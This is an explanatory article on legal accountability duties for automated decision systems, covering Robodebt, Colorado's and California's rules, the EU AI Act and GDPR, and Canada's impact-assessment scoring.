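# Accountability duties for automated decision systems in design, deployment and monitoring, and the gaps in their enforcement

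## What accountability across the life cycle means

An automated decision system is software whose output an organisation uses to decide something about a person. The output may be a score, ranking, classification, recommendation or the decision itself. Employers use these systems to sort job applicants, lenders to refuse or price loans, landlords to screen tenants, and governments to grant or reclaim benefits. Since the late 2010s, legislators, researchers and campaigners have tried to attach duties to each stage of a system's life: to assess it before release, to tell people about it and review its decisions while it is in use, and to monitor it as it changes. Some of these duties are now law. In 2026, two of the most ambitious laws, in Colorado and the European Union, were weakened before their main duties took effect.

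A simple system, such as a welfare agency's program, may apply a rule that a programmer wrote, refusing every claim from a household whose income exceeds a fixed limit. Anyone who can read the code can check that rule against the statute. A lender may instead use machine learning. The developer gives a program the records of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and the program adjusts a statistical model until the model's estimates fit those outcomes. The lender then refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above a cut-off. Nobody wrote the rule that links an applicant's job history to the score, and any skew in the old loans can carry over into the new decisions.

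In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) count software that only advises as part of automated decision-making. They include any automated process that gives a human decision-maker information on which the decision wholly or partly rests. They contrast this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which keeps its stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The difference matters in practice because an organisation can often put an employee somewhere in the process, which may take the decision outside those stricter rules.

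### Who answers to whom

Much of the literature on automated decisions uses a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which is narrower than the everyday sense of being responsible or open. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor, judge the answer and impose consequences. Cobbe and colleagues add that the account must be good enough for the forum to carry out its role, whether that means awarding a legal remedy or ordering a correction.

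Publishing information is therefore not enough for accountability. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on applications of large language models, calls transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". An agency that posts its algorithm online is still unaccountable if nobody has the power to make it change anything.

Five parties recur in the laws and proposals. The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. The affected person is the subject of the decision. An auditor, usually from outside, tests the system or inspects the records, and a regulator can investigate and, in most regimes, impose penalties. In the lending example, the software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the loan applicant is the affected person. The bank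 answers to the financial regulator, and to a court if the applicant sues. The software company may answer only to the bank, under their contract, unless a statute makes it accountable to others. A government department that writes its own software is both developer and deployer.

Whether an account is useful depends on who receives it. A court assigning liability, a rejected applicant and an elected committee each need different documents. Cobbe and colleagues say the information should be relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its audience. They also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who commission and run a system do not think to record the organisational decisions around it, so no account is available when someone asks for one.

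### Why one check is not enough

The life cycle of an automated decision system consists of design, deployment and monitoring. Design runs from the first decision to automate, through the choice of rules or training data, to testing and release. Deployment concerns individual decisions: what the organisation tells people, who reviews a contested result, and how. Monitoring means checking many decisions over time for errors, unequal outcomes and change. Deployment and monitoring both go on while the system is running, but monitoring can reveal a mistake repeated across thousands of files, which a reviewer correcting a single file may never notice.

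The argument for duties at every stage is that harm can arise or become visible at any of them. Some harm follows from a design choice, such as a formula that contradicts the statute or a model that predicts the wrong thing, and clear notices and a well-run appeals process will not fix that choice. Other harm depends on how the system is used. A score that is fairly safe as one item in a caseworker's file becomes dangerous when it automatically triggers a letter to someone who moved house three years ago. Some harm becomes visible only later, once there are enough cases to show a pattern, or once the system or the population has changed. Chaturvedi and colleagues, writing about language models, point out that suppliers update models after release and deployers alter the material around them, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later.

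Duties at each stage cost money and create paperwork. Cobbe and colleagues themselves warn of a "transparency paradox", in which a mass of badly chosen information hides what matters, and that logging everything creates privacy and surveillance problems. The evidence that the duties work is also thin. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms in their field rather than measured them. The alternative of leaving organisations free in design and making them pay for damage afterwards depends on affected people discovering that a system harmed them and being able to prove it, and the remedy arrives after the harm. The history of one Australian scheme shows how long such a remedy can take.

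### Robodebt, stage by stage

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme in which Australia's Department of Human Services used software to claim back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. It involved no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined the programme at length. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview of its findings in full.

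The software compared the earnings recipients had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Employers often gave one figure for a whole year, but the law set benefits by actual income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights. For example, a casual worker might earn $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, claim benefits in the other 13, and truthfully report no income for those. The software would spread the $13,000 over 26 fortnights and compare the resulting $500 with the worker's report of zero for each fortnight on benefits. If $500 was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the department would assume it had overpaid the worker and raise a debt, unless the worker could prove otherwise.

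**Design.** The department knew of both the legal and the arithmetical problem before launch. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. That year the Department of Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A briefing in February 2015 told the responsible minister that the plan needed new legislation. By 3 March a draft for Cabinet stated that it did not, and the draft did not mention averaging. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the measure on 25 March. A pilot that year reached 2,600 people, and about 60% of them never responded. Averaging was the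 default for people who did not respond, so this was a plain warning, but a draft brief on the results never went to the head of the department. Nobody tested the online screens with users before the full launch.

**Deployment.** Under the old procedure, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, obtained pay details from the employer. The department handled about 20,000 such files a year. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, more than forty years of work at the old pace, and its savings depended on removing staff from the process. The burden of proof moved to recipients, who had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. The Commission's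 overview records that by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those subject to the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. The Commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

**Monitoring.** From 2016 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. Instead of appealing or stopping, the department recalculated the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, told parliament that the Commission had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal found averaging wrong, according to the transcript in the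 Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. A law firm's draft advice of August 2018 reached the same conclusion as the tribunal, but officials never had it finalised. The government abandoned the practice only after two people had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt.

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The scheme was budgeted to save $4.772 billion, but the inquiry estimated that it saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of about $565 million. Families of people who had died by suicide gave evidence to the inquiry.

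Restoring human review did not fix the scheme, because the fault was in the design and only changing the design could correct it. In early 2017 the department restored a manual step before the software could apply an average. Averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the following three financial years, because staff were applying the same unlawful method.

Robodebt happened even though formal duties existed. Australia had an ombudsman, an information commissioner, an office that coordinated government legal advice, and the tribunal, but the Commission found that none of them had hindered the scheme. When the ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false explanation of it. His report found that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted the report for years. These bodies were forums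 in the sense used above, but they received untrue accounts or lacked the power to stop anything.

Consequences for individuals came late and were limited. The Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose findings are in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The new body found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and another intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions in its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

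### From proposals to law

Most early proposals dealt with government, and with the period before release. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in 2018 by Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed that public agencies examine a system's likely effects before adopting it and open the result to outside researchers and public comment. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, made a version of this compulsory for federal departments, with heavier duties for systems rated more harmful. In the United States, members of Congress introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to extend assessment to large private companies, but none became law.

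Later proposals covered more of the life cycle. The non-profit group AlgorithmWatch wanted systems assessed both before and during use. Its *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* proposes a quick triage for signs of risk, followed, if any appear, by a transparency report on the risks and the measures against them. The report becomes more demanding as the number of warning signs increases. AlgorithmWatch would also list every public system in a register, arguing that people cannot contest a system they do not know exists.

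Cobbe and colleagues drew on English administrative law for an approach they call reviewability. A judge reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided bias and ensured that the proper person made the decision, rather than whether the outcome was right. Reviewers can check much of this for software without examining the model's internal workings, by using records of the factors its designers chose, the data they trained it on and what went into a particular decision. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records from commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Their approach fits Robodebt well, because the formula was trivial and the decisive evidence was in emails, drafts and legal advice.

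In 2022 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, published model rules on impact assessment that a legislature could adopt for its public administration. In 2023 the Australian inquiry recommended that the government publish its business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that it consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and has accepted all of them, at least in principle.

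The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, went furthest. It sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit. The duties range from risk management before release to monitoring afterwards. Colorado also passed a broad law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments.

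### The change of direction in 2026

Colorado's law never took effect. The legislature delayed it and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the final Senate vote. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers must give deployers technical documentation covering intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and must tell them about material updates. Deployers must notify people at the point of interaction and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the system's role in plain language. People can ask for their data, correct factual errors and request human review.

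These are real duties, but nearly all of them apply to deployment. The law no longer includes the impact assessment, the only document in which a deployer would have had to describe possible harms before they occurred. A law of this kind would have given Robodebt's recipients an explanation and a reviewer, but it would not have required anyone to examine the formula before launch.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties without removing them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. High-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains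 that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. A company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the Act. The National Law Review cautions against reading the amendment as a general pause, and other parts of the Act already apply. Still, an applicant rejected by a hiring system in Europe today cannot rely on the high-risk duties, which will not cover such systems before December 2027. Recent work by Chaturvedi and colleagues still uses the old date, wrongly stating that the high-risk duties have applied since August 2026.

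New York City and California have narrower rules. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring a recent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Stages it reaches | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Organisations that process personal data in the EU or, in many cases, about people there | Design (data protection impact assessment) and deployment (information, human review of solely automated decisions) | Since 25 May 2018 |
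| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Design, deployment and monitoring | Since 1 April 2019 |
| New York City's hiring law (Local Law 144) | Employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools | Design (bias audit before use, repeated yearly) and deployment (notice) | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy act that make significant decisions with such technology | Design (risk assessment) and deployment (notice, opt-out, access) | Duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
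| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Mainly deployment; in design, documentation for deployers; later, notice of material updates | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Design, deployment and monitoring | Stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027; systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |

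## Deciding which systems and which organisations are covered

Before an organisation assesses, explains or monitors anything, it has to decide whether its software counts as an automated decision system under the relevant law and, if so, which of the companies involved owes the duty. In most cases the organisation decides both for itself, and a mistake stays hidden until somebody complains or investigates.

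### Which software, which decisions and which firms

Legislators have struggled to write definitions that exclude trivial software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a review of American state bills from 2021, gave the example of a New Jersey bill, which covered any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision-making". The Forum pointed out that this wording would require an impact assessment for a program that estimates hourly traffic in order to close highway lanes. It preferred a California bill limited to high-risk uses that "materially impact a person".

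Newer laws define the technology broadly and list the subjects of the decisions they cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that processes personal data and computes an output used "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also excludes advertising, money-laundering controls and fraud prevention.

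Such exclusions can decide a case before anyone looks at how the software works. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives a driver deactivated by fraud software as a typical case for the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In Colorado, the same driver faces both the exclusion for fraud prevention and a definition of employment that requires an employer-employee relationship, which many platform drivers do not have.

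Laws also differ on whether they cover software that only follows rules written by a programmer. New York City's hiring law covers only tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside both definitions. Neither the GDPR nor Colorado's definition has such a limit.

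Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares California's and Colorado's rules in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. California's rules apply to a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's rules have no minimum size and include non-profits. California's list of covered decisions omits insurance and public benefits.

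Colorado exempts some organisations because other rules already bind them. As amended by the Senate on 6 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) treated insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they were subject to the state's existing insurance law on algorithms. It also exempted most health-care organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except when they hire. The House later amended the bill, and the official summary of the final act confirms only that specified entities are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

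### How much the output must matter

Most disputes about scope concern the link between the software's output and the final decision. Four of the five main tests depend on how people use the output, while the AI Act's test depends mainly on what the developer built the system for.

Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The idea comes from a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. Rijo explains that EU data protection authorities read "solely" to include cases where the human involvement is only a token review, so the article still applies if an employee approves every score. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

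The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the test in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and supplies the score to lenders. It argued that the lender made the decision, not SCHUFA. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise two companies could divide the work so that neither was answerable, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would say that it had decided nothing.

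A pending reform would rewrite Article 22 but still limit it to "solely" automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in the data protection part of its Digital Omnibus package, to turn the article into a list of cases where such decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision instead. The existing text was still the law when Rijo described it in October 2026. Britain has already moved further. Since 5 February 2026 its version of the GDPR has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve special categories of data such as health.

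**California: "substantially replace".** Technology counts if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for human involvement, and the reviewer must meet all of them:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

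If one condition fails, the business has substantially replaced human decision-making and the rules apply.

New York City's statute uses the broad phrase "substantially assist or replace", which the city's rules narrow to three situations. The employer relies on a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else; gives that output more weight than any other single criterion; or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each is therefore covered by the law, while one that gives the score and three other criteria 25% each is not.

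To "materially influence" a decision under Colorado's statute, a system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trifling one, and must affect the outcome, for instance by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial or clerical uses do not count.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards for how large a factor an automated system's output must be in a decision for the law to apply. Standard 1 would exclude only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact, however much other factors weighed. Standard 2 would exclude any factor that was not substantial, so an output could fall outside the law if independent information played a significantly larger part.

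Under both standards, if the decision-maker saw a score or ranking of the person and the decision agreed with it, the output was presumed to have mattered unless the deployer produced evidence to the contrary. Under Standard 1, good evidence would be a judgement recorded before the decision-maker saw the score. Under Standard 2, it would be an independent review of substantial other information by someone with the necessary understanding and authority. That comes close to California's three conditions, except that in Colorado the deployer has to prove them.

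According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the state's October draft used Standard 2. The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, quotes a presumption in the final rules that applies to a ranking or score "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". Staney writes that to rebut it, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter could disagree.

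The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. The employment entry covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) lets a developer treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate their characteristics, such as likely performance at work.

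The developer applies this exception to its own product and must document its reasoning before release. No authority approves the conclusion in advance.

### One hiring tool under five laws

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for one job. A tool bought from a software company and trained on records of past hires scores and ranks every applicant. The recruiter reads the top 20 files and chooses whom to interview. The other 180 applicants get a rejection email without anyone having opened their files. Assume that the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply, and that the job and the applicants are located where each law discussed would cover them.

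| Law | The 180 unread applicants | The 20 the recruiter read | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Outside, if the recruiter really weighs each file and does not draw strongly on the score | Whether a person weighed the application |
| California | Covered | Outside, if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Whether a qualified person analysed more than the ranking |
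| New York City | Covered | Covered, because the tool screened everyone | Whether rank alone, or rank above all else, decided who went forward |
| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this | Whether the ranking affected the outcome |
| EU AI Act | Covered from 2 December 2027 | Covered from 2 December 2027 | What the developer intended the tool for, and that it profiles applicants |

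The 180 applicants whose files the recruiter did not review are the easy case, because the ranking alone decided their outcome. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a significant automated decision, and the recruiter's work on the other 20 files does not count as intervention in these. In California, a human's choice of the cut-off of 20 does not meet the second condition, because it was made in advance, without analysis of any particular applicant.

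*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, confirms that an employment decision includes screening at any point in the process. However, the city's law applies only to people who have applied for a specific job. If a recruiter used a tool to pick 20 names from a bank of 200 résumés and then invited those people to apply, the law would require neither an audit nor a notice.

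A recruiter did look at the 20, and the laws differ on what effect that has. Under the European and Californian tests on human involvement, the employer is not covered if the recruiter's reading was genuine. In Colorado the employer needs evidence that it was. The reading does not affect the tool's classification under the AI Act, because the tool profiles applicants and so the Article 6(3) exception does not apply.

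If the employer instead told the recruiter to open all 200 files, with the ranking shown beside each name, the recruiter could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in an hour and forty minutes. The employer could then argue that Article 22 and California's rules no longer apply to any applicant, and that in New York the ranking is just one criterion among several. A regulator could answer that 30 seconds is a token review, but would first have to find out how long the recruiter spent. Colorado's presumption would still apply to every applicant whose ranking the recruiter saw, and the outcome under the AI Act would not change.

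### Developers, deployers and the companies between them

Most hiring and lending software passes through several companies before it affects an applicant, so each law also has to assign duties among them. New York City has the simplest rule, which requires the employer to make sure the tool has been audited. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, although it may commission an audit and share it with customers.

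Colorado divides the duties between deployers and developers. A deployer is anyone doing business in the state that deploys a covered system. A developer is anyone who makes a covered system commercially available, builds a component intended for one, or deliberately changes another system's use so that it becomes a covered system. But a component maker is not a developer if it did not actually know that its component had gone into a covered system. An original developer no longer counts as one when an unaffiliated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended, marketed or contracted use.

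These provisions leave a gap when an employer adapts general software. An employer might take a general-purpose language model, write instructions for scoring job applicants and connect the result to its recruitment system. The maker never offered the model for hiring, so the maker can rely on the protection for original developers. Changing the software's use would ordinarily make the employer a developer, but the Colorado General Assembly excluded anyone who develops a system for internal purposes and does not supply it to others, so the employer is only a deployer. It must still notify applicants and offer them human review, but no company has to document the system's known limitations and risks, which is the main design duty left in Colorado's law.

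The AI Act reaches the opposite result on the same facts. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the developer if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The employer in the example would take on all the developer's duties. The original developer would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use. Suppliers of components to a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help they will give, with an exception for most free and open-source components. An employer with one recruiter and a set of instructions may not expect to become a developer, and may lack the information about the model that a developer needs.

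The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) uses the term "midstream developers" for companies that build products on other companies' models. These companies would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for any covered system inside their products and pass it on to customers. But if the maker of the underlying model isn't required to provide any, the midstream developer has nothing to pass on.

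Outsourcing makes it unclear which company is responsible, a problem that SCHUFA also raised in Europe. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked who should owe the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. Its draft defined "deploy" as making use of a covered system in a way that materially influences a decision, which is broad enough to include an employer that never operates the software. Colorado's draft definition would therefore put the duty on the company that uses the score, whereas the SCHUFA judgment put it on the company that produces it. A rejected applicant can identify the employer more easily, but the agency is more likely to know why the score was low.

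### The dispute over width

Business groups wanted Colorado to move towards California's test. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the "non-de minimis" threshold significantly lower than California's and warned that uncertainty could disrupt routine business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that Colorado's definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and the GDPR. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the state to accept that automated sorting of cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. An employer could use that argument for the tool in the example, which only chose the files a human would read, but the argument does not account for the 180 files that no human read.

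Crenshaw makes a better point against the October draft, which presumed influence whenever the decision agreed with an output the decision-maker had seen. A competent recruiter will often reach the same view as an accurate tool without its help, so agreement does not show that the tool influenced the decision. Crenshaw adds that employers have less reason to pay for careful review if it does not exempt them from the law.

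The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued instead that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. The altered hiring example shows how this could happen. Under a test that depends on human involvement, a company can avoid the law by adding a step that takes less than two hours. The applicant cannot see whether the step was genuine, and a company that has decided it is outside the law need not even tell the applicant that it used a tool.

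A presumption is a reasonable answer to that problem because the employer holds nearly all the evidence. It can record what the recruiter read and when, which a rejected applicant cannot do. Crenshaw's objection is a good reason to let employers rebut the presumption, as the rules do, but a weaker reason to abolish it. Compliance does cost businesses money, though nobody has measured how much. Crenshaw complains that the state published no quantitative estimate, and Colorado has no size threshold that would exempt small firms.

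Another of the Chamber's requests would have created a broader exemption. Crenshaw asked Colorado to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds and "if-then" cut-offs, are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. Robodebt's formula also exercised no discretion, but it applied the same wrong calculation to everyone, and its harm grew with the number of people it reached.

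The AI Act avoids arguments about what a recruiter did, because it classifies systems mostly by their intended purpose. But it too has a loophole, because a developer can classify its product as not high-risk by describing it as preparing files for an assessment and denying that it profiles anyone. The developer must document that reasoning, which a regulator can then test. Colorado has no equivalent requirement for a deployer that judges itself outside the law, and will see the deployer's evidence only if it asks for it.

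## Assessing impact before release

An organisation may have to write an impact assessment before releasing a system that one of these laws covers. The assessment sets out whom the system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it, and the organisation renews it later. Legislators took the idea from fields such as environmental law, where a dam's builder studies its effects before construction starts. Before launch, Robodebt's officials already had much of the evidence they needed. An assessment is meant to put such evidence in front of someone who can still stop the project.

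### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a benefits agency receives 50,000 disability claims a year. It wants to buy a model, trained on past decisions, that would approve the strongest claims, refuse the weakest 10,000 and leave the rest to caseworkers.

The agency starts by describing the decision, the law that governs it, the part the software would play and the alternatives. The alternatives might include hiring more caseworkers, shortening the claim form, or letting the software approve claims but never refuse them. Assessment forms often leave them out. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites earlier research that found most toolkits assume the organisation has already decided to develop the system.

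The agency then lists the people affected, including claimants, their families and their carers. The effects it counts depend partly on whom it answers to. In *Obligations to assess*, Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) argue that measuring an "impact" implies that somebody is already responsible for preventing and repairing harm. An agency that answers only for its budget will tend to measure savings and processing times.

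For each harm, the agency rates likelihood and severity separately. If 3% of the automatic refusals are wrong, 300 people a year lose money they are entitled to. That is only 0.6% of all claimants, but the harm can be severe, because each of the 300 may go months without an income. The risk for one group can also be much higher than the overall rate. If people with mental illness make 5,000 of the claims and receive 150 of the wrong refusals, their risk is 3%, nine times that of other claimants.

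Consultation can give the agency facts it lacks. A disability organisation might know that people with certain conditions often send their medical evidence late, so their claims look weak when the model scores them. Legislators have been cautious about requiring consultation. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which never passed, would have required companies to consult employees, outside experts and advocates for affected groups, except where that was prohibitively difficult, as Oduro and colleagues explain. The EU only encourages public-sector deployers to consult such groups, according to the law firm Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI*. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) wants consultation throughout the process and assessors with expertise in fundamental rights.

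The agency next identifies mitigations. It might send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, or hold weak claims for six weeks so that late evidence can arrive. It should then rate the harms again, because a safeguard may reduce one risk but not another, and a caseworker who sees the model's low score may simply agree with it.

Someone with authority must then decide whether to go ahead. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, argues that an assessment must leave open the option of halting a deployment. Halting is much harder once the agency has signed a contract and promised the savings to its finance ministry, so the assessment has to begin before procurement. If the agency proceeds, it publishes the result so that claimants and their advocates can challenge it, and sets a date for renewal.

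### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal departments go through these steps with an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The version of 28 May 2026 has 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
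| Project | Reasons for automating, people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use, how it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment; how long they last and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
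| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, when, and what it did with the answers | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

The raw impact score is the sum of the risk points. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

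Some duties apply at every level, such as testing and monitoring outcomes, consulting the department's lawyers before development, and offering people a way to challenge a decision. Others become stricter as the level rises, and the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set them out as follows.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
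|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation | Notice, plus published documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
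| Human role | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plans for system failure | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government has amended the directive since then. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposed keeping the human final decision at Levels III and IV, extending notice to every level, and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. The adopted text is numbered differently from the proposals, so neither they nor the earlier directive can be relied on for the current wording. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according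 to *SCITUS* (2026), a guide to fitting an American risk framework to Canadian rules.

Now suppose the agency's claims model has a raw score of 54% of the maximum, or about 91 points. That puts it in Level III. If the agency earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% threshold, the score falls by 15%:

54% × 0.85 = 45.9%

The system is now in Level II, so under the 2023 duties it could refuse claims without a human making the final decision and would no longer need the deputy head's approval. The same deduction moves any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II. It also moves a Level IV system with a raw score of up to 88% to Level III, where it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

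The deduction has a reasonable basis, since it rewards departments for consulting people and protecting data, and a well-protected system may need less supervision. But a department gets the whole deduction at 62 mitigation points and none of it at 61. A department whose project is just above a boundary therefore has a strong reason to find one more point, while modest improvements to a project with 40 points do not improve its score. The deduction can also remove the safeguards that matter most to the person refused, in exchange for answers about consultation and record-keeping.

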